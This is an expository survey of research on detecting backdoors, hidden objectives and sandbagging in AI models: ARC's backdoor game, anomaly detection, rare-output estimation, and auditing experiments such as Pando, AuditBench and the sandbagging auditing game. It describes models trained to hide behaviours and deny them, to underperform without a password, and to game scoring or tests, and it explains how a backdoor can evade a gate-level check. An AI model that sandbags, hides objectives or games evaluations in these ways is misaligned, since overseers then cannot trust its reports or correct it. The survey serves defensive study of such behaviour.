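The Alignment Research Center proposes variants of the game to study such questions. In one, the attacker would have to obtain f by training on a data set. In another, he could choose the trigger himself as long as it passed a test that takes a lot of computation, much as a deceptive model might wait for evidence of deployment that its developers could not easily fake. In a third, the defender would see every step of the attacker's computation.

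## Decision trees, where the path taken gives the trigger away

When the attacker may use any polynomial-size circuit, an efficient defender can lose the backdoor game even though she can read the circuit. Christiano and colleagues also study decision trees, a simpler class of functions for which reading the function makes her task very easy. She follows the suspect input through the tree once, counts the different input bits that determine its path, and rejects the input if there are too many.

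A decision tree is a flow chart that tests one input bit at each branching point. The path goes left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1, and ends at a leaf, which holds the output, 0 or 1. For example, a tree might output 0 if x₁ = 0 and otherwise test x₂. If x₂ = 0, it outputs 1. Otherwise, it outputs the value of x₃. This tree has four leaves, at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3.

If the input is uniformly random, each new bit checked on a path is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In the example, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Depth counts only distinct bits, because checking the same bit again excludes no further inputs.

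### Why the trigger ends up deep

Suppose the trees in the game have at most 1,000 leaves, and the original tree f and the altered tree f\* may disagree on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs, or about one in a trillion. The defender rejects any input that reaches depth 20 or more.

She rarely rejects a clean input. Each leaf at depth 20 or more receives at most one input in 2²⁰, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves. A random input therefore reaches one of them with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

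In the backdoored case, the trigger x\* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and a leaf at depth b in f\*. The two paths test at most a + b different bits, so at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs match x\* on every bit tested. These inputs reach the same two leaves as x\*, and the leaves hold opposite outputs, so f and f\* disagree on all of them. Since f and f\* may disagree on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, a + b must be at least 40.

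The attacker cannot control a, because he chose f before the trigger was drawn at random. The trigger is therefore like any other random input to f, and it reaches depth 21 or more with probability at most 0.05%. Otherwise a is at most 20, so b is at least 20 and the defender rejects.

Suppose x\* reaches a leaf at depth 10 in f, and that leaf holds a 0. The attacker can replace the leaf with a chain of 30 further checks, which leads to a 1 only if all 30 bits match those of x\*. This adds only 30 leaves to the tree, but x\* is now at depth 40. With a chain of five checks, x\* would be at depth 15 and escape the rule, but f\* would differ from f on one input in 32,768, far more than the game allows.

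In general, for trees with at most s leaves and a failure rate of at most δ, the defender rejects when 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s. The proof requires the permitted disagreement ε to be less than δ²/s². With s = 1,000 and δ = 0.1%, that limit is 10⁻¹², so ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ is just small enough.

The vote among freshly trained copies works even when f and f\* disagree much more often than the depth rule allows, but it may take exponential time. If the inputs have 100 bits, trees with 1,000 leaves have a VC dimension of at most about 10,000. By Christiano and colleagues' bound, the vote then fails at most 0.1% of the time even if f and f\* disagree on six inputs in a billion, which is thousands of times the depth rule's limit.

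The proof also requires the input bits to be independent. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 on half of all inputs but are almost always opposite. Hardly any inputs then have both equal to 1, so a shallow leaf in f and a shallow leaf in f\* could share very few inputs, and a + b could be small. Such dependence is common in real data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for instance, usually have similar brightness. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar rules would work for other functions that are constant over large regions of inputs, perhaps even without uniform inputs, but they have not proved it.

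### One evaluation or thousands of examples

Measuring the depth takes about as long as running the tree once. The defender needs no samples, and no trusted examples of normal behaviour.

A learner needs many examples to learn a decision tree. Take a tree with 1,024 leaves, all at depth 10, where a coin toss decided each leaf's output. Even a learner who knew the tree's shape would need about 2,400 random examples to see nine-tenths of the leaves, and would have to guess the outputs of the rest. The problem is much harder for a learner who doesn't know the shape. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient method for learning polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples, although one exists for learners who can choose their queries.

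White-box access is valuable here because it saves time. Given unlimited time, the vote would catch the same triggers from inputs and outputs alone.

The depth rule detects only that an input is getting rare treatment. A tree for approving loans might have a deep leaf for a legitimate but very unusual applicant, and the rule would reject that applicant as it would a trigger. In the example with 1,000 leaves, the theorem limits such false alarms to about 950 per million random inputs, but it doesn't help distinguish them from real triggers.

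### Defences that read the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the way the function computes its output on the suspect input. The depth rule is their main example. The vote is not mechanistic, because it treats the function only as a source of labelled examples.

Christiano and colleagues think their alternative to the vote, which compares the function with a random one close to it, could become more mechanistic. With a neural network, the defender could approximate this by making small random changes to the weights, without training anything from scratch. The researchers have some hope that this could also reveal odd behaviour that was already in f, since the random choice depends very little on small details of the function it is centred on.

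Thomas Read found a Boolean formula on which a check based on the depth rule's idea fails. Boolean formulas combine input bits using "and", "or" and "not" gates. In this check, the defender records the values entering each gate on the suspect input and works out how often a random input produces the same pattern at that gate. A very rare pattern is treated as a sign of a trigger.

### A backdoor made of ordinary gates

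Read's example works for any number of variables. With four, writing ab for "a and b" and ∨ for "or", the original and backdoored formulas are

f = x₄x₃

f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), f gives 0 because x₄ = 0. In f\*, the inner bracket is 1 because x₁ = 1, and it stays 1 through the remaining steps, so f\* gives 1. Multiplying out the brackets turns f\* into x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The two formulas therefore disagree only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0, which is one of the 16 possible inputs.

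The six gates of f\* receive these values on the trigger:

| Gate | Values entering it on (1, 1, 1, 0) | Result | Inputs that give this gate the same values |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ = x₄ and x₂ | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
| g₂ = x₁ or g₁ | 1, 0 | 1 | 6 of 16 |
| g₃ = g₂ and x₂ | 1, 1 | 1 | 6 of 16 |
| g₄ = x₄ and x₃ | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
| g₅ = g₃ or g₄ | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 of 16 |
| Output = g₅ and x₃ | 1, 1 | 1 | 5 of 16 |

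At every gate, at least a quarter of all inputs produce the same pattern as the trigger. In longer versions of the formula, the trigger is much rarer (one input in 2⁴¹ with 41 variables), but every gate still receives each possible pattern at least one time in eight. The multiplied-out version of the formula would reveal the trigger, because the part that joins the first 40 variables with "and" equals 1 on only one random input in 2⁴⁰.

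The formula hides the trigger because its intermediate values can be 1 for two different reasons. For example, g₃ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and also if x₄ and x₂ are both 1. On the trigger, g₃ is 1 because of x₁, but the next gate receives the same value in either case. In the longer versions, when a late intermediate value is 1 on a random input, it is almost always because of the last variable, whereas on the trigger it is because of a long run of earlier ones. The hashed function poses the same difficulty, but here it arises within a single formula and without cryptography.

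Comparing values from distant parts of the formula would expose this backdoor, since x₄ = 0 and an output of 1 occur together only on the trigger. But a formula with a million gates has about 500 billion pairs of gates, and an attacker could presumably spread the evidence over larger groups of gates. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it. Multiplying out all the brackets doesn't work in general, because a formula of 30 two-variable brackets joined by "and" turns into about a billion terms. Whether every polynomial-size formula has an efficient defence is the same open question as for shallow circuits.

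### Rare outputs and the limits of sampling

In a tree, the defender can calculate how rarely random inputs take a path by counting the bits on it. Nobody has such a formula for neural networks, and running a network on random inputs is useless for estimating the probability of an event that happens once in a trillion runs. Since 2025, ARC has worked on the more general problem of estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running it on samples.

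The main motive is to prevent rare catastrophic outputs. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center imagines a detector C that outputs 1 if a model's output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers would search for the kinds of input most likely to lead to catastrophe and train the model to behave better on them. To do this they need the average of C over those inputs, which is the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose C outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

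A model more capable than C might fool C. The Alignment Research Center still plans to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, applied to the cases where C outputs 0. Developers would train the model to avoid flags as well as catastrophes. A good estimator would therefore not replace the discriminator in this plan.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the structure of the network. Suppose a simple argument gives an average of 0 for a network with n input bits, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tests. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, since there is no argument yet that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. It can do better only when given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

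The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that there is always a suitable explanation not much longer than the list of the network's parameters. Given this explanation, a mechanistic estimator should be at least as accurate as sampling in the same running time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. In a more practical version, another algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation in about the same time. This would roughly double the cost of producing a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. People would not have to understand the explanation, which could be as large and unreadable as the network.

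### Random networks

ARC's clearest results are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) whose weights are random, as they are before training starts. MLPs are simple neural networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to every neuron.

One can calculate the average output of a very small network without sampling. Let x and y be independent draws from a standard bell curve. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(3x + 4y), another computes ReLU(x), and the output is twice the first minus the second. The sum 3x + 4y follows a bell curve with standard deviation 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Applying ReLU to a bell curve centred on zero gives an average of 0.399 times the standard deviation. The average output is therefore 2 × 5 × 0.399 − 0.399, or about 3.59. Sampling would need about 300,000 runs for a typical error of 0.01.

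In deeper networks, the sums no longer follow exact bell curves, and the neurons depend on one another. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by tracking quantities called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and second-order cumulants describe how much each neuron varies and how pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows, so with K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once need special handling. When Wu and colleagues left it out, the error stopped shrinking with width.

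For networks of fixed depth, they prove their best algorithm reaches a given small error n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly use ReLU. In networks 256 neurons wide, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, it began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers admit their code often takes longer than sampling on a real machine because they have not seriously tried to optimise it.

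The cumulant method's advantage grows for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that gives 1 only when a neuron's input exceeds 3, so the average output became a small probability. They set a compute budget equivalent to about 5,695 samples. On that budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. The cumulant method kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat every method they compared it with down to nearly one in 57 million. In the decision tree example, about one random input in a trillion follows the trigger's path to depth 40, which is still far rarer.

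In ARC's earlier work on rare outputs of language models, the best results came from importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, reports that white-box methods also beat plain sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several other random problems, such as counting the solutions of a random logic formula. Its methods roughly match or beat sampling on most of them but are further behind on the permanent, a relative of the determinant in which every product has a plus sign.

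Depth is still a serious obstacle. AIcrowd, a competition platform, says that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. In 2026, the two opened a contest to improve on these estimates, and ARC announced at least $100,000 in prizes. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons, according to the participant jamesrahenry in *predicting a network without running*. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by another entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 public networks. That entry used the same carefully spaced inputs for every network, so it is evidence that a method can beat random sampling at this depth, but not that it can do so by analysing a particular network's structure.

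### What training adds

A random network has no hidden mechanism for a discriminator to find. Training creates structure, and some of the higher-order cumulants that the method ignores may matter a lot in a trained network. ARC suggests giving the estimator advice about which cumulants to track and updating that advice at every training step.

Progress on trained networks has been limited. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported a partial method for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the weights after that layer. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network, 8 neurons wide, to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

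ARC argues that good estimates for the most advanced models would let developers catch deceptive alignment during training, even if a model behaved well on every training input. Developers could then train against the estimated probability of a dangerous event without ever seeing it occur. Such an estimate describes the model's behaviour over a whole distribution of inputs. To classify a single input, as the depth rule does, a discriminator would also have to identify the internal event that made the input unusual.

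Wu and colleagues expect that estimating the behaviour of trained networks, or of networks an adversary has chosen, will probably require access to the training history or the adversary's selection process.

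## Language models trained to follow a hidden rule

Researchers can plant a rule in a language model and vary what an observer may see. Because they know the rule, they can score the observer's answers. The undetectability theorems cover every efficient detector, but these experiments test only a limited number of tools on particular models, so a better tool may exist even if all of those fail. A tool that succeeds on an ordinarily trained network does not contradict a theorem about networks built with cryptography. Unlike the theorems, the experiments can measure how much the weights help an observer who has today's tools.

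### Decision trees planted in 720 models

A tool that inspects a model's internals may look useful even when asking the model a few good questions would have revealed just as much. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "elicitation confounder" and presents an experiment designed to control for it.

The language models were trained to make yes-or-no decisions with small decision trees. Some models decide whether to buy a car, some whether to watch a film, and some whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input has ten named fields. For a car, five of these have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price. A tree of depth d, where d is between 1 and 4, tests the same d of the ten fields on every path.

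The researchers built each tree into a model by fine-tuning (further training) Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They trained each model on 100,000 examples in about a thousand different phrasings and kept it only if it then followed its tree on more than 95% of new inputs.

The models also differ in whether and how they explain their answers. One group learned only to answer yes or no, a second learned to add the true reason, and a third learned to add a false one. Suppose a tree answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A model from the second group gives these three conditions as its reasons. A model from the third group gives the same answer but attributes it to fields that have no effect on it, such as the user's authorisation and the complexity of the request. There are 20 models for each combination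 of topic, depth and type of explanation, making 720 in all.

An agent made of two other language models then tries to predict each model's decisions. GPT-5.1 receives ten random inputs with the model's answers and writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 other inputs. In one version, GPT-5.1 also sees how the model explains its ten answers. To obtain these explanations, the researchers give the model its own answer followed by "because" and let it continue for ten tokens, or word fragments. In other versions, GPT-5.1 sees the output of one interpretability tool, run on the same ten inputs:

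- Gradient attribution calculates how strongly a small change in the numbers that represent each field would shift the model between yes and no.
- Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant of this with different rules for tracing the effect back through the network.
- The logit lens converts the activations of an intermediate layer into words, as if the network ended at that layer.
- A similarity tool compares intermediate activations with the vectors that represent the input words.
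- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning.
- Circuit tracing follows how such features influence one another and the final answer.

The table gives the average percentage of new decisions that each method predicted correctly.

| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
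|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity to input words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among random trees (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

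When the model gives its true reasons, asking for them works best, although RelP is close enough that the difference may be chance. Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way. When the explanation is missing or false, the two gradient tools add 2.6 to 4.7 points over the examples alone, which the paper's abstract rounds to 3 to 5. The other four tools range from 1.7 points worse to 0.5 points better, so GPT-5.1 gained nothing reliable from them.

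For the last row of the table, Zhong and colleagues used a program that draws 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten examples, and takes a majority vote among the rest, without a language model or access to the weights. It does about as well as gradient attribution. The program was written with the knowledge that the rule is a small tree over the ten fields, and in this experiment that knowledge helped about as much as access to gradients.

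Deeper trees were much harder for every method. For models without explanations, RelP reached 97% at depth 1 and 90% at depth 2, but only 61% at depth 4, where the examples alone gave 57%. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves. If inputs are equally likely to reach each leaf, ten random examples reach fewer than eight of them on average. Gradients on those ten inputs can indicate which fields matter, but not the model's answer at a leaf that no example reached.

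The gradient tools helped more with finding the right fields. Zhong and colleagues scored this on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing fields and wrong ones. For models without explanations, RelP raised the average score from 62 to 78, and from 34 to 57 at depth 4.

To find out why the other tools failed, the researchers examined the raw scores each tool gives to the fields in 80 of the car models. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% of the variation in ordinary gradients, but only about 2% or less for the logit lens and the autoencoders. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field was being scored, because some field names get high scores whether or not the model uses them. An activation can represent the colour of the car without affecting the decision to buy it, and a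 discriminator needs information about what affected the decision.

An AI coding agent spent about 25 hours testing 78 variants in search of better tools, but the best one improved on RelP's accuracy by only one or two points.

### Too few examples, or too little time

RelP's lead over the examples alone was about ten points when the agent had only three examples, and it narrowed as the number rose towards 50. Access to the weights therefore reduced the number of examples the agent needed, whereas in the backdoor game on decision trees it reduced computing time.

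Gradient descent learned each of *Pando*'s rules from 100,000 labelled examples, so an observer who could query the model for as many examples could learn the rule the same way, without looking at the weights. This makes the rules unlike a pseudorandom function, which can't feasibly be learned from examples. The agents struggle with these models because they have few examples.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve an observer's accuracy. Let I be the information, measured with natural logarithms, that the tool's output carries about the model's answer on a new input, beyond what the examples and the explanation provide. If the observer makes the best possible use of all the available information, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √(I/2). For example, if I is 0.005, the limit is five percentage points.

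This limit assumes an observer with unlimited computing time, who could work out the hashed function's short key from queries. By this measure, the code adds no information and I is practically zero. An efficient observer could not find the key this way and would need the code. *Pando* measures the value of white-box access when examples are scarce, whereas the cryptographic results concern functions for which even unlimited examples would not help in practice.

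*Pando* presents its test as an easy one, because the models are small and the inputs label every field, and argues that tools which fail here are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That is plausible for a search for hidden decision rules, but less clear for tools such as autoencoders, which might be better at picking up a broad theme, like an interest in AI policy, than at identifying which of ten fields a tree uses. The agents also had to work with random inputs, and choosing their own would probably have helped them most with the deeper trees.

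### Alice, Bob and the same answer for two reasons

*Pando*'s agents predict what a model will answer, whereas ARC's discriminator already has the answer and must determine whether the usual reason produced it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on a task much closer to ARC's.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that mention a person. For some people, such as Alice, the model should answer correctly. For others, such as Bob, it should follow a faulty rule of thumb. This rule sometimes gives the correct answer, so the model can produce the same output in two different ways.

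The trusted examples were all easy Alice questions. The detector then had to classify hard Alice and Bob questions without having seen a labelled Bob example. This setup reproduces ARC's assumption that people can vouch only for normal behaviour in simple cases.

In the original data, every normal question contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed using only the absence of that name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with sixteen for each type of question, and used different names in the trusted examples and the test. For one standard detector on Mistral, these changes made the task harder, or at least no easier, for every subject except modular addition (addition with remainders).

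Most of the detectors measure how unusual the model's activations are compared with those on the trusted examples. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much the trusted examples vary in each direction. A difference of 2 adds little to the distance in a direction where they typically vary by 10, but a lot where they vary by 0.1. Another measure, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Some detectors apply these measures to estimates of how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. One detector uses only the model's behaviour. It rephrases the question to suggest another answer and measures how much the model's response shifts.

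Johnston and colleagues measure each detector by the probability that it gives a random Bob question a higher anomaly score than a random Alice question. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over all subjects, the best detectors that had only the trusted examples scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The detector that rephrased questions did no better than guessing on Mistral, scoring 0.51. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test questions scored higher than all of these, at 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

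The scores were about as high on questions where Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer as on questions where their answers differ. For example, the local outlier factor with activations scored 0.84 on Mistral when the answers were the same and 0.81 when they differed. The detectors evidently did not depend on the answer being wrong, a property that ARC's proposal requires.

Performance varied greatly between subjects. These are averages over all the detectors:

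| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

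No detector worked for every subject on both models, but some of the low scores are uninformative. Llama did not learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hard questions about science, hemispheres or whether one sentence follows from another, so there was no second mechanism to detect. The science data were also flawed because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, which meant the test questions differed from the trusted ones in more than the name. The population data had a similar flaw. The clearest failure was on sentiment, where Llama learned Bob's rule but the average detector did hardly better than guessing.

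One of the high scores is also suspicious. Mistral barely learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob in modular addition, yet detectors separated the two kinds of question with a score of 0.88. They may have detected the type of name rather than a difference in how the model reached its answer. This could also have contributed to the high scores in other subjects, because a model has to recognise the type of name before it can choose the corresponding method. Such a detector would be useless in the SmartVault if the action sequence contained no cue equivalent to Bob's name.

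Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same subjects and layers, whichever measure of distance they used. Detectors based on each part's contribution were weaker overall but sometimes worked where the activation-based ones failed. Simply joining the two kinds of data did not improve the results.

For arithmetic, the best detectors scored almost perfectly on both models. If they were responding to the method and not just the name, this is evidence that efficient discriminators exist for these models and that one can find them from trusted examples alone. The failures are much weaker evidence about whether a discriminator exists, because most of these detectors are simple statistical tests, which can miss a difference between two mechanisms, as in Thomas Read's Boolean formula.

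### What an auditor can find by asking

An auditor who examines a whole model does not know what the hidden behaviour is or which inputs reveal it. How much she can learn from queries alone depends largely on how often the behaviour appears.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained small models to predict death or disability from the records of stroke patients, then planted one flaw that was easy to reach in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others made the risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The researchers also wrote a program to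 look for these three types of flaw, and it found all 24.

In a smaller test, Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two unflawed neural networks and asked it to describe what they compute. Its descriptions reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only query the networks. Both networks were tiny, with at most two hidden layers, so this comparison is weak evidence about large language models.

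Each group whose risk the flawed models underestimated contained at least 6% of the patients, so a few dozen random queries would almost certainly include some of its members. The same auditor would miss a backdoor that responds to one input in 2¹²⁸. GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that the researchers had not planted. Of 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed the check they had fixed in advance. Most of those described real but small jumps in the predictions, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

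In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied 56 language models that do not readily disclose what they do. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 behaviours. Some always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models, by a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit to it. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of these methods.

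The auditor is an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model and, in most versions, use one other tool. At the end of its investigation it makes ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any is right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three most successful tools were all black-box, returning only the model's outputs. One gives the model a piece of text to continue outside the chat format, one has it write the user's next message, and one supplies the opening words of its answer. An ordinary chat window usually does not allow these queries. The tools did not improve the agent's success rate when it had to write the prompts itself, but the rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% when an auxiliary language model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all.

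Tools that use the model's activations helped less. They included a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an "activation oracle" (a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words). Two others steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against admissions, the activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they had used the stronger training, agents with these tools did three to four points worse than agents with chat alone.

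Which tools helped depended on the hidden behaviour. Some models are sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In one such model, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with the autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with text completion. No white-box tool helped with the models that favour Anthropic's researchers. But when these models wrote the user's side of a conversation, the users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

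The comparison between the two kinds of access is not entirely fair. The auxiliary model gave the best black-box tools many more prompts than the agent would have tried. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle worked from activations on 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that depends on a specific context may leave little trace in those activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the autoencoder returned features related to competitive programming, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. When text completion was available without the auxiliary model, agents never used it in two-thirds of the runs.

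A low success rate in *AuditBench* can therefore mean that the tool's output lacked the information, or that the agent used it poorly. In a theorem about efficient detectors, both would count as failures of this detector, and the question would be whether another detector could succeed. The hardest models were those trained on example conversations and then trained, by the stronger method, not to admit their behaviour. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. They are probably still easier to audit than some real cases, because fine-tuning for a single narrow behaviour tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations.

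### Models that hide their abilities

In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams of human auditors searched for a language model's hidden objective. Three teams discovered that the model exploited flaws in how its trainers scored it. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure does not show which of the two it needed. All four teams examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the game could not measure how often they would have reported one in a model without it.

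Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worries that a dangerous model might pass safety tests this way. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of its researchers and their collaborators prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the input contained a password. Cedar did so on most kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

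A second team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging. It had the weights throughout, but during the first 160 person-hours it could not train the models or calculate gradients. It then received another 80 person-hours in which it could also train each model on up to sixteen correct solutions to a test. It did not learn its results between the two phases. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that it assigned to each model:

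| Model | In fact | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas tossing a coin would have given two or three on average. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for use. The probabilities may overstate the team's confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for an honest one.

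In the first phase, the team relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and new prompts often improved honest models as much as they improved Cedar. The team even found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although Yew was a copy of the small model the team had been given as a trustworthy reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Comparing the weights might have quickly shown that Yew was a copy, but the rules forbade the team from working out which original model each one came from.

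The team's white-box tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest one. The probe's scores were consistently high on Cedar, and the team would have reached a better verdict by trusting them. But the double negatives also triggered the probe, and on Oak it failed the team's checks. The team had no way to separate real signals from false ones, so it gave the probe little weight.

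Training worked better. A single correct solution was enough to make Cedar perform at least as well as it did with its password, which persuaded the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The same method would have raised Oak's success rate on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before trying it. Training also raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by ten points, although Baobab was not sandbagging. An improvement after training can therefore mean either that the model was sandbagging or that it just learned something.

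Taylor and colleagues tested only one team on five models in the main game, so they can't estimate how often each method would succeed. The second phase gave the team more time as well as more access. The comparison also favours probes over prompting, because the researchers who prepared the models could train them against black-box tests but not white-box ones.

A password-locked model resembles a backdoored one, but the team didn't need the password because Cedar performed poorly on ordinary inputs, where training could correct it. A classifier with a signature lock, by contrast, behaves normally on those inputs.
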